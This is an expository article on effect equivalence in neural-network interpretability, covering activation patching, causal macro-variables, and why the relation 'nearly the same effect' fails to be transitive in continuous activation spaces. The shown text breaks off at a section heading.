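# Approximate effect equivalence and the failure of transitivity in continuous activation spaces

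## Effect equivalence and the macro-variables built from it

Two internal states of a neural network are effect-equivalent if setting the network to one has exactly the same downstream effects as setting it to the other. Grouping equivalent states together gives a macro-variable, each value of which stands for a whole group of states, much as one temperature stands for every arrangement of gas molecules with the same average kinetic energy. The idea comes from research on causation and is also used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. In practice, two measured effects rarely match exactly, so methods treat effects as the same when they differ by less than some tolerance. It is then no longer obvious that the states fall into groups.

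### Activations and their effects

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one it receives. The list at a given layer for a given input is called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, which is continuous because each number can vary smoothly. In large language models, d is in the thousands.

Splitting a simple feedforward network at one layer gives two functions. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) calls them the representation map, from the input to the activation, and the task map, from the activation to the final output. Effect equivalence depends on the task map, because an activation affects the output only through that map.

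Researchers probe this second half of the network with activation patching, in which they overwrite an activation with a chosen value and let the rest of the network run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing a selected activation with the one saved from the Louvre run. If this shifts the output towards "Paris", the replaced activation was related to which landmark the prompt was about. The patched output usually falls somewhere between the two unpatched outputs.

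The effect of an activation x, written F(x), is the value a chosen downstream quantity takes when x is in place. In a language model, a patch typically replaces the activation at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word), while the activations at other positions still come from the original prompt. F is therefore well defined only once the experimenter has fixed the prompt, the location of the patch and the rest of the set-up. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports patching experiments on sentences such as "the actor will see the student" that aimed to make the model name a linguist instead of the actor. The patch worked at the subject token in early layers and at the final token in late layers, while the same replacement in the wrong place has little effect.

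The experimenter also has to choose what to measure, such as the logit difference (a logit is the raw score a language model gives a candidate next word), the probability of the correct word, or its rank among all the candidates. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, and they warn that a poor choice can change what a patching result seems to mean. In their example, a component that adds 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice matters even more for effect equivalence because it determines which activations count as equivalent. An activation that puts "Rome" barely ahead and one that puts it far ahead have the same effect if F(x) is the top-ranked word, but different effects if F(x) is the logit difference.

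### Equivalence relations and partitions

Sorting activations by their effects relies on the idea of an equivalence relation. A relation on a set is an equivalence relation if it is reflexive (everything stands in the relation to itself), symmetric (if x stands in it to y, then y stands in it to x) and transitive (if x stands in it to y, and y to z, then x stands in it to z). "Was born in the same year as" is an equivalence relation on people. Every equivalence relation partitions its set into classes that do not overlap and together contain every element. To see why, write x ~ y for "x is equivalent to y", and [x] for the set of everything equivalent to x.

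1. By reflexivity x belongs to [x], so the classes leave nothing out.
2. If [x] and [y] have some member z in common, then x ~ z and z ~ y (by symmetry), and so x ~ y (by transitivity).
3. Anything equivalent to y is then equivalent to x, by transitivity again, and vice versa, so [x] and [y] are the same class.

The second and third lines require transitivity. The relation "has a parent in common with", for example, is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same mother, Ben and Clara have the same father, and Anna and Clara have no parent in common. The set of people related to Anna contains Ben but not Clara, while the set of people related to Ben contains all three. These sets overlap but are not the same, so they are not classes. No partition can match this relation, because "is in the same class as" is always transitive. Any partition of the three will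 either separate two people who share a parent or put together two who do not.

The easiest way to get an equivalence relation is to start from a function. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) note in *Computational Mechanics* that any function on a set partitions it into classes of elements on which the function takes the same value. Belonging to the same class is reflexive, symmetric and transitive because equality is. Two activations x and y are effect-equivalent when F(x) = F(y), so effect equivalence partitions activation space whatever F is.

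### The causal partition

The standard version of this construction comes from causal feature learning, a framework for finding causes in raw measurements when nobody knows in advance which variables matter. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, began with images. Single pixels rarely cause a viewer to react, so the task is to identify the feature of the whole image that does. To find it, they treated two images as equivalent if changing the picture to either one gives the same probability of the reaction.

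Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extended the definition to effects with many possible outcomes. Call a fully detailed state of the cause a micro-state, and write man(i) for an intervention that sets the system to micro-state i without directly touching anything else. Then

i₁ ~ i₂ if and only if P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every outcome j.

The probabilities that define effect equivalence must come from interventions, not passive observation, because a barometer predicts the weather but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. The equivalence classes make up the causal partition, and the macro-variable has one value for each class. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction in which two histories of a process count as the same state if they give the same probabilities for its future (Shalizi and Moore, *What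 Is a Macrostate?*).

The 2016 paper illustrates the definition with a simulated experiment on 100 neurons. An image with a horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and an image with a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. The bar's position and some random pixels vary from image to image, but neither affects the neurons. The causal partition therefore puts thousands of different images into four classes: horizontal bar only, vertical bar only, both, and neither.

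Eberhardt's lecture slides, *Causal Macro Variables*, reduce the recipe to a rule: merge states that have the same causal effect, and stop where merging would make the result of an intervention ambiguous. The resulting classes give the coarsest description that keeps all the causal information. To set the macro-variable to the value c, one sets the system to any micro-state in class c, since all of them have the same effect. A researcher who has measured the effect of one member of each class can therefore predict the effect of every other.

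Chalupka and colleagues worked with discrete sets throughout. The 2014 paper explicitly excludes the continuous case, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) still assumes that the macro-variable has finitely many values. The definition doesn't need this assumption, because equality is transitive in a continuous space too. It carries over directly to a neural network, where the micro-state is an activation and the intervention is a patch. If the effect is the model's probability distribution over next words, the formula above applies unchanged, with j running over the vocabulary. If the effect is a single number, such as a logit difference, the formula reduces to F(x) = F(y).

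### An activation with two numbers

In a simple example, an activation is a pair of numbers (u, v) and the output is their sum, F(u, v) = u + v. The activations (1, 4), (2, 3), (5, 0) and (−10, 15) all give 5, so they are effect-equivalent, as is every other point on the line u + v = 5. Each possible output has its own line. These lines are parallel and together cover the plane, so they form a partition in which every activation lies on exactly one line. The macro-variable identifies that line. The natural label for a line is the sum s = u + v, but any labeling that gives different lines different labels would work equally well, such as 3s + 7.

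Let s = u + v and r = u − v. The pair (s, r) contains the same information as (u, v), since u = (s + r)/2 and v = (s − r)/2, but the output depends only on s. A patch that changes r and keeps s fixed has no effect on the output, so the macro-variable includes only s.

Neither u nor v alone can serve as the macro-variable, because it depends on both, and examining them one at a time would miss it. For example, knowing that u = 2 gives no information about the output unless v is also known. Distance in activation space is also a poor guide to equivalence. The points (0, 0) and (100, −100) are far apart but equivalent, while (0, 0) and (0.1, 0) are close together but not equivalent.

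The same thing happens on a larger scale in real networks wherever a layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix W. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that if Wn = 0, adding the vector n to an activation h doesn't change the product, because W(h + n) = Wh. In the two-number example, W is the row (1, −1)'s counterpart (1, 1), and the harmless changes are the multiples of (1, −1), which run along the lines. The paper extends the idea from one matrix to all the computation that follows, and calls the changes that don't affect its result the "behavioral null-space".

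Small changes to F alter the partition a good deal. If the rest of the network responds only to whether u + v is negative, the infinitely many lines merge into two half-planes, and the macro-variable has two values. If the output is instead (u + v)², then u + v = 5 and u + v = −5 both give 25, so those two separate lines form a single class. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) also groups inputs by output, but it treats each connected piece as its own class, so it would count the lines as two classes. Effect equivalence groups two activations with the same effect even if every path between them passes through activations with different effects.

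### What interpretability researchers want from them

Anyone with a neural network's weights and the necessary hardware can compute every activation exactly. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) grant that this already amounts to a complete causal account of the network's behaviour, but object that it gives people no understanding of the network. They compare networks to the weather and the economy, where so many small variables interact that people can understand the system only through larger-scale variables.

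Effect equivalence offers a principled way to choose macro-variables, because a macro-variable built from it leaves out exactly the internal differences that have no downstream effect. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to show why this is the right amount to leave out. A pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and someone shows it a crimson card. It is misleading to say that the pigeon pecked because the card was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. The better explanation is that the card was red, because red is the class of all colours with that effect on the pigeon. Similarly, the sum is a better explanation of the two-number network's behaviour than u = 2 and v = 3, which give too much detail.

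None of this guarantees that the classes will match a concept people already have. Shalizi and Crutchfield advise readers to picture the classes in their theory as possibly pathological sets rather than the neat blobs in their diagram. The classes also depend on the chosen effect. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, rejects the idea that a system has one true set of macro-variables. An insect, for example, may do better to group what it sees by brightness and motion than by faces and objects. A language model's activations on the Colosseum prompt reflect the landmark, the language of the sentence and the kind of statement it is. Two activations that differ only in language could be equivalent if F measures which city the model refers to, but would not be if F measures which language it writes in next.

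Effect equivalence requires effects to be exactly equal. In the two-number network, (2, 3) gives 5 and (2, 3.0001) gives 5.0001, so they belong to different classes, although few people studying the network would want to separate them. Geiger and colleagues make a similar complaint about exact abstraction, which either holds or fails, and add a graded version with a cutoff. We can do the same for effects by choosing a distance d(F(x), F(y)) and a tolerance ε, and counting x and y as having nearly the same effect when the distance is at most ε. Exact equality of effects partitions the activations because equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The relation "nearly the same effect" would need all three properties to sort activations into classes as well.

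## Why exact equality of effects almost never holds between activations

Effect equivalence always sorts activations into classes, but in a continuous space each class usually contains only one activation that anyone will ever observe, so the classes are of little use. Two activations are equivalent only if every number in their effects matches exactly, and each number that has to match typically removes one dimension from the class.

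### Counting dimensions

Suppose F maps an activation of d numbers to an effect of r numbers. Near a given activation x, a small step v changes the effect by about Jv, where J is the r × d Jacobian matrix of F at x. The rank of J is the number of independent directions in which the effect can move. When J has full rank r, the steps with Jv = 0, which leave the effect unchanged to first order, form a space of dimension d − r. By the implicit function theorem, the activations near x with exactly the same effect as x then form a smooth surface of that dimension.

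The network F(u, v) = u + v has d = 2 and r = 1, so its classes should have dimension d − r = 1, and they are lines. This count can be wrong where the rank drops. For example, the derivative of (u + v)² is zero everywhere on the line u + v = 0, so the rank there is 0 and the count gives dimension 2, but the activations with output 0 form only that line.

Classes are often curved. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) contains worked examples of small networks with three inputs whose classes are curves, as the formula gives for r = 2. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applies the same geometry to Transformers and gives an algorithm for moving around inside a class. The algorithm finds the directions that J sends to zero, takes a short step along one of them, and recalculates. Each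 straight step leaves a curved class slightly, so the algorithm only stays near the class, and Benfenati and colleagues recommend short steps to limit the error.

The same count applies to patching. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) overwrite the last token's activation after the first layer and record the same token's activation after the last layer. In Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest model they use, both activations contain 896 numbers.

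If the effect is a single number, such as a logit difference, then r = 1 and the classes have dimension 895. There is a separate class for every value in the continuous range the logit difference can take. Each class has zero volume in the 896-dimensional space, like a sheet of paper with no thickness in a room, so an activation picked at random has no chance of landing in a given class. Two activations recorded from different prompts will therefore practically never have exactly the same logit difference, even though each has infinitely many equivalents.

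Every further number in the effect removes another dimension from the classes. If the effect is the whole final-layer vector and J has full rank everywhere, then r = 896 and the classes have dimension 0. Each activation then has a neighbourhood in which no other activation has the same effect. Activations far apart may still have the same effect, but no class contains a curve or any other continuous set. Using the probabilities of all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary as the effect would not raise r further, because the model computes them all from the same 896 numbers.

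### A faint second output

Adding one weak output to the two-number network shows how fragile exact classes are. Let F(u, v) = (u + v, δu), where δ is a fixed number. If δ = 0, the second output is always 0 and the classes are the same lines as before. For any other δ, suppose (u, v) and (u′, v′) have the same effect. The second output gives δu = δu′, so u = u′, and the first output then gives v = v′, so every class is a single point. This matches the dimension count, since J has rows (1, 1) and (δ, 0) and determinant −δ, so its rank is 1 when δ = 0 and 2 otherwise.

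However small δ is, any two points on the line now belong to different classes. With δ = 0.000001, for example, the effects of (2, 3) and (5, 0) are (5, 0.000002) and (5, 0.000005), which are the same for most purposes but not exactly equal. The macro-variable used to be the sum, but now it has to record both u and v, so it discards no information.

Trained networks seem to have many outputs of this faint kind. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, on 1,000 text samples. The ratio of a layer's largest stretching factor to its smallest was typically between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and around a million in the earliest. The ratio would be infinite if a layer flattened some direction completely, so these layers have full rank, and so does the product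 of their Jacobians. But the effective rank of that product, a measure that gives little weight to directions with little influence, was only about seven. They ran each layer on one token at a time, which leaves out any influence through other tokens. On these figures, the exact classes are single points, although a small patch along most directions would barely change the final layer. Much of this insensitivity comes from training. In another model, OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the effective rank from about 326 to about 42.

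### A measure-zero event

In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that their definition has this problem. They study how winds over the equatorial Pacific relate to sea temperatures, using wind and temperature maps that are each a grid of 9 by 55 numbers. They write that the conditions for non-trivial macro-variables amount to "a measure-zero event when taken in their strict form". A set of measure zero has no volume, like the single value δ = 0 among all the values δ could take, and a random choice hits it with probability zero. The simulated neurons that pulsed with probability 0.8 satisfied the strict conditions only because the researchers had written that number into the simulation.

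Chalupka and colleagues still use macro-variables, but they conclude that any science that does so must presuppose that the strict conditions hold at least approximately. Taking this approach in their own analysis, they first looked for macro-variables with four states, a number they chose themselves. Two of the four temperature states matched El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña.

A trained network is not a random choice, but a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) is evidence that training does not push δ to exactly zero. The theorem concerns whether two different prompts can produce identical activations at the last token, and its proof has three steps.

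1. The squared distance between the two activations is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.
2. For any two different prompts, some choice of weights gives different activations. The function is therefore not zero everywhere, and random initial weights avoid a collision with probability one.
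3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume, so training doesn't lead into the measure-zero set either.

Similar reasoning applies to patching. Suppose x and y are two different activations, chosen without regard to the weights, and the effect F is the final-layer vector. If every later layer added nothing, x and y would reach the end unchanged, and F(x) and F(y) would differ. So F(x) = F(y) holds only for a measure-zero set of weights.

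Nikolaou and colleagues also searched directly for collisions, where two different prompts produce identical activations. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer they tested. They then took ten prompts with very similar activations, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. A person can still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two words exactly the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word at the input).

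### Where exact equality does occur

The argument so far assumes smooth functions, full rank and exact real numbers. Exact equality can occur when one of these assumptions fails.

Inactive ReLU units can give different activations exactly the same effect. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If F(u, v) = ReLU(u + v), every activation with u + v ≤ 0 has the effect 0, so half of the plane is a single class. The ReLU has a corner at zero, so it is not real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues list non-smooth functions among the ways to create collisions, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) places the ReLU slightly outside the scope of a related proof.

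This exception matters less in Transformers than the example suggests. Each layer adds its result to the activation instead of replacing it, so differences that an inactive unit blocks remain in the activation. Many language models also use smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as the SiLU. For an input of −10, the SiLU outputs about −0.00045, and nearby inputs give slightly different outputs.

Exact equality does hold between activations that differ only in a direction no later component uses. Many models pass the activation through a step called LayerNorm before each component uses it. LayerNorm begins by subtracting the average of the activation's numbers from each of them. If every later component receives the activation through LayerNorm, adding the same constant to all the numbers doesn't change the output, so every class of activations with equal effects contains at least a line. The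 OLMo models that Janiak and colleagues study use LayerNorm. Qwen2 lacks this exception because it uses RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the average.

A direction in activation space that has only a weak effect on later layers can be mistaken for one that has no effect. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) rank the 2,304 directions of an activation space in the model Gemma-2-2B by their average influence on the final layer. They call the top 1,536 "live" and the other 768 "quiet", but warn that the quiet directions do not necessarily form an exact null space. They also tried several other cutoffs.

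Their ranking uses a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 prompts, and averaging can hide an effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a direction has a strong effect in every context, but the sign of the effect varies between contexts so that the average is exactly zero. Effect equivalence depends on the individual Jacobians, and in this example each of them maps the direction to a nonzero effect.

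A computer stores each number with finite precision, so the activations it can represent form a vast but finite grid, and different activations can round to the same point. To see how coarse the grid must be for this to happen, von Strauss recorded last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts drawn from 100,000 texts, and rounded each number to one of a limited set of evenly spaced values. No two activations coincided at the model's normal precision or at 8 bits (256 values), but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits (16 values).

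Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and still found no collisions, presumably because rounding weights changes the function F without making its inputs coarser. Rounding activations does produce exact classes, but they reflect the number format and are weak evidence about what the network has learned.

The most useful exception in practice is a discrete target. If F(x) is the top predicted token, it can take at most 151,936 values in Qwen2-0.5B, so the 896-dimensional space divides into at most that many classes. A small enough change to an activation doesn't change the top token unless two tokens are tied for first, so the classes are regions of full dimension.

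They are exact only because F discards the scores, so an activation that puts "Rome" barely ahead shares a class with one that puts it far ahead. Sampling from the model's probabilities would soon reveal the difference. F also separates activations that are almost the same. One prompt in the experiments of Janiak and colleagues is "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the top prediction is "quiet". If one activation at the end of this prompt gave "quiet" a probability of 0.41 and "dark" 0.40, and another gave "quiet" 0.40 and "dark" 0.41, F would put them in different classes.

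### Binning the outcomes

*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* proposes extending the causal partition to continuous outcomes by dividing the outcome's range into m bins. Two states count as equivalent if intervening to set either one gives each bin the same probability. The bins can be equally wide, hold equal numbers of cases, or follow a more elaborate statistical rule.

Binning does reduce the number of equations. A full probability distribution over a continuous outcome can take infinitely many numbers to describe, but m bins have only m probabilities. Because these add up to 1, only m − 1 can vary freely, so r is at most m − 1. For example, sorting a language model's next word into nouns, verbs and everything else gives m = 3 and r = 2, and where the rank is full, the classes in Qwen2-0.5B have dimension 894.

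Even with broad bins, two activations are equivalent only if their bin probabilities match exactly. If one activation gives nouns a probability of 0.300000 and another gives them 0.300001, the two are not equivalent. There is still a continuum of classes, and two recorded activations practically never share one. Using fewer bins makes the classes larger, but this remains true until only one bin is left and every activation is equivalent to every other.

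Binning works differently when each activation determines a single logit difference. Each bin then has a probability of 0 or 1, so m bins give at most m classes. These classes are as well defined as the top-token classes, but they too can separate nearly equal effects and group less similar ones. With cuts at 1 and 2, logit differences of 0.999 and 1.001 fall into different bins, while 1.001 and 1.999 share one.

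*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* acknowledges that its partition may be trivial when every state has a different effect, and then considers partitions that satisfy the condition only approximately.

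## Why "nearly the same effect" is not transitive

Two activations x and y have nearly the same effect, written x ≈ y, when the effect distance d(F(x), F(y)) is at most the tolerance ε. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not, in general, transitive, so it need not divide activations into equivalence classes.

### Small steps add up

Suppose first that d is a metric, the standard mathematical notion of distance. A metric is 0 only between a thing and itself, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from p to r is never more than the distance from p to q plus the distance from q to r. The absolute difference between two logit differences and the straight-line distance between two final-layer vectors are both metrics.

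Reflexivity holds because d(F(x), F(x)) = 0, which is at most ε. Symmetry holds because d(F(x), F(y)) = d(F(y), F(x)). Mathematicians call any relation with these two properties a tolerance relation, whether or not it is transitive.

For transitivity, suppose x ≈ y and y ≈ z. The triangle inequality gives

d(F(x), F(z)) ≤ d(F(x), F(y)) + d(F(y), F(z)) ≤ 2ε,

and 2ε is not good enough. Nor can a cleverer proof improve on it. In the two-number network F(u, v) = u + v, the activations (0, 0), (ε, 0) and (2ε, 0) have effects 0, ε and 2ε. Each is related to the next, but the first and last are 2ε apart and so are not related.

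A chain is a sequence of activations in which each has nearly the same effect as the next. Applying the triangle inequality once per step shows that the effects of the two ends of an n-step chain differ by at most nε. Continuing the sequence above to (nε, 0) reaches that limit exactly. With ε = 0.01, a chain of 1,000 steps can connect two effects that differ by 10. The difference may be smaller, since later steps may undo earlier ones. The bound also implies that connecting two effects a distance D apart takes at least D/ε steps.

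Measurement error adds up in the same way. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis by Majeed (2021), considers estimates that may each be wrong by up to ε. If two estimates differ by at most ε, the true values can differ by up to 3ε, because each estimate can add up to ε of error to the measured difference. A patching effect averaged over a sample of prompts has this kind of error, so the true difference across even a single step of a chain may be larger than the measured one.

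An effect that consists of many numbers can have a separate tolerance for each of them. *Defining rough sets using tolerances compatible with an equivalence* (2018) does this by treating two objects as similar if they differ by at most a set threshold on every attribute. This is still only a tolerance relation, so it need not be transitive. If one logit rises in steps of exactly its own threshold while the others stay fixed, each step is within tolerance, but the total change over two steps is not.

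### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The nε bound depends on the triangle inequality, and one of the most common measures in patching studies doesn't satisfy it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/Q(j)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes j. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, perturb activations in the smallest GPT-2 model and measure the effect as the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities and the ones it gives after the change.

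KL divergence generally changes when P and Q swap places, so the relation "KL divergence at most ε" may not be symmetric. An easy fix is to require both directions to be at most ε. A bigger problem is that KL divergence can violate the triangle inequality. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the worst case for Gaussian distributions (bell curves and their higher-dimensional versions). Two small steps of ε₁ and ε₂ can lead to a total of about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂). If both steps are ε, the total can be about 4ε, whereas a metric would allow at most 2ε.

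The expression equals (√ε₁ + √ε₂)², which is 4ε when both steps are ε. For small differences, KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance, so the square roots add. For example, if three bell curves have standard deviation 1 and means 0, m and 2m, the KL divergence is m²/2 between neighbours and (2m)²/2, four times as much, between the outer pair. Ten such steps give 100ε. For larger steps, the worst case is slightly worse. With ε = 0.1, the exact formula of Xiao and colleagues gives about 0.50 after two steps, compared with 4ε = 0.40.

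A language model outputs a distribution over tokens. For such distributions, if the KL divergence from the first to the second and from the second to the third is at most ε, no fixed multiple of ε bounds the divergence from the first to the third. Suppose three activations give some token the probabilities 0.01, 0.00001 and 10⁻²⁰, and divide the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions. The KL divergence is about 0.06 from the first distribution to the second and about 0.0003 from the second to the third. From the first to the third it is about 0.40, nearly seven times the sum of the two steps. More extreme probabilities can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

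Researchers who want the nε bound can instead use a metric on distributions, such as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. "Nearly the same effect" is still not transitive under such a metric.

### Five activations

A small example shows what the failure looks like. Let F be a single number, let the effect distance be the absolute difference, and let five activations a, b, c, d and e have the effects 0.00, 0.08, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.33. The tolerance is ε = 0.10. The effect distances are:

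| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| b | 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| d | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |

Neighbours are always less than 0.10 apart, and every other pair of different activations is at least 0.15 apart. Each activation is therefore related only to itself and its immediate neighbours. The chain from a to e has four steps, so the bound allows its ends to differ by up to 0.40, and they actually differ by 0.33.

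Another way to group activations is to collect ones that are all related to one another, adding members until no more will fit. In the example, this gives {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {d, e}. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) calls such maximal groups classes of tolerance and notes that they can overlap. Here b, c and d each belong to two groups, so the groups can't serve as the values of a macro-variable, which must assign each activation exactly one value.

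No partition can match this relation, just as none can match the relation of sharing a parent. A partition that keeps every related pair together puts a and e in the same class, although they differ by more than three times the tolerance. Any other partition separates at least one pair with nearly the same effect, and clustering algorithms differ in which pairs they separate.

Majeed's thesis has the same problem with simplified models of an environment. Majeed counts two models as similar if the long-run rewards they predict for each action never differ by more than ε. The aim is to rank the models, and a proof that the best one ranks first assumes that similarity is transitive. It isn't, which Majeed calls "a serious issue". To restore transitivity, Majeed goes through the models in a fixed order and gives each a group label. Having the same label is transitive, but it is a different relation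 from being similar.

### From Poincaré's weights to tolerance spaces

Henri Poincaré described the same pattern in human perception in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). The book reports experiments in which people could not tell a weight of 10 grammes from one of 11, or one of 11 from one of 12, but easily told 10 from 12. If the weights are labelled A, B and C, and "=" means "feels the same as", the results are A = B, B = C and A < C. Poincaré called this an "intolerable disagreement with the law of contradiction" and argued that the need to remove it led people to invent the mathematical continuum, in which A, B and C are different numbers that the senses are too coarse to separate.

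On Poincaré's account, better instruments do not help. With a microscope, we may be able to tell A from B, but there will be some new element D between them that we still cannot distinguish from either. Poincaré went on to define a physical continuum as a system of elements in which one can get from any element to any other by a series of steps, each too small to notice.

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman gave the idea its modern form and name in the early 1960s, in work on visual perception. According to *Tolerance spaces* (2012), Zeeman did not mention Poincaré. In *Tolerance Automata* (1967), Arbib restates the definition of a tolerance space as a set with a reflexive and symmetric relation on it. His examples include the plane, where two points are related when they are less than ε apart, and the visual field, where two points are related when the eye cannot tell them apart.

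Arbib applied tolerances to abstract computing machines. One construction uses a tolerance on a machine's outputs to define a tolerance on its internal states. Two states are close if, for every input string up to a chosen length, the machine's outputs from those two starting states are close. This relation is similar to "nearly the same effect", but for a machine with discrete states, and the chosen length partly corresponds to the choice of F in patching.

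The same problem arose in economics, where theories of preference usually assumed that indifference is transitive. A person's options would then divide into classes of equally good ones. Luce (1956) dropped this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* because people cannot perceive arbitrarily small differences in how good things are. In Luce's counterexample, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Between these two cups are 399 others, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

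When the effect F is a single number, the activations form what Luce called a semiorder. Say that x is clearly above y if F(x) exceeds F(y) by more than ε. This relation is transitive, because if x is clearly above y and y is clearly above z, then F(x) exceeds F(z) by more than 2ε. In the example, e is clearly above c and c is clearly above a, so e is clearly above a. Transitivity fails only for the relation of having effects that differ by at most ε, which is the relation that was supposed to define the classes.

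The drinker is indifferent because of a limit on perception. A researcher with a patched network can usually measure the difference between 0.08 and 0.15 but has decided to ignore small differences, which doesn't change the mathematics.

### When the relation is transitive

"Nearly the same effect" is transitive on some sets of activations, and there is an exact condition for this. Arbib uses "component" for the set of all activations that chains can reach from a given activation. Different components never overlap, because two chains that meet can be joined into a longer one. Components are the classes of the transitive closure, the relation that holds between any two activations linked by a chain. The diameter of a component is the largest effect distance between two of its members or, if there is no largest distance, the smallest number that none of the distances exceeds.

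The relation is transitive exactly when every component has a diameter of at most ε. The proof has two halves.

1. Suppose the relation is transitive. Then the first activation in any chain is related to the third, hence to the fourth, and so on to the end. Any two members of a component are the ends of some chain, so their effects differ by at most ε.
2. Suppose every component has a diameter of at most ε, and let x ≈ y and y ≈ z. Then x, y, z is a chain, so x and z are in the same component. Their effects differ by at most ε, so x ≈ z.

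With ε = 0.10, the five activations form a single component of diameter 0.33, so they fail the condition. The relation on them is transitive if and only if ε is below 0.08, when at most b and c share a class, or at least 0.33, when all five do.

With a tolerance of 0.10, the relation would be transitive if the five effects were 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, 0.50 and 0.53. They would form two components, with diameters 0.04 and 0.03, and these components would be the equivalence classes. Any tolerance from 0.04 up to, but not including, 0.46 would give the same two classes. The relation is transitive when the effects fall into groups no wider than ε, separated by gaps wider than ε.

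### A continuous space has no gaps

The full activation space has no such gaps if F is continuous, meaning that a small enough change to an activation changes its effect as little as one likes. This space consists of all lists of d numbers and is connected, which means it cannot be split into two non-empty pieces where every point has a surrounding ball that lies entirely within its own piece. If F is continuous on a connected space, a chain joins any two activations for every ε above zero.

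To prove this, take any activation x and let C be its component.

1. Let y be in C. By continuity, there is a small ball around y in which every activation has an effect within ε of F(y). A chain from x to y can reach any of them with one more step, so the whole ball is in C.
2. Let z be outside C. There is a similar ball around z. If it contained a member of C, a chain could reach that member and then step to z, which would put z in C after all. So the whole ball is outside C.
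3. If there were any activations outside C, then C and the rest would be two separate pieces. A connected space has no such pieces, so C contains every activation.

The transitive closure therefore has only one class, so its macro-variable has only one value and gives no information about what the network will do. A smaller tolerance makes the chains longer but leaves all activations in the same class. In the two-number network, going straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0) takes 10 steps when ε = 0.1 and a million when ε = 0.000001. The result also holds if KL divergence replaces the metric, because the proof uses only continuity and symmetry. KL divergence is continuous when every token has a probability above zero, as is normally the case in language models, and the relation is symmetric if it requires the divergence to be small in both directions.

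If the activation space is connected, all the activations form one component. By the theorem and the condition on diameters, "nearly the same effect" is then transitive for a continuous F only if every effect lies within ε of every other, which puts all the activations in a single class.

Another way to get an equivalence relation from a tolerance relation is to group activations that have the same neighbours, meaning the activations they are related to. *Defining rough sets using tolerances compatible with an equivalence* calls the resulting relation the kernel. It is an equivalence relation because it requires the sets of neighbours to be equal. In the example, all five activations have different sets of neighbours, so the kernel puts each in its own class. If F can take every real value, the neighbours of an activation with effect s are those with effects from s − ε to s + ε, so two activations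 have the same neighbours only if their effects are equal. The kernel is then the same as exact effect equivalence, while the transitive closure puts all activations in one class.

### Activations that real inputs reach

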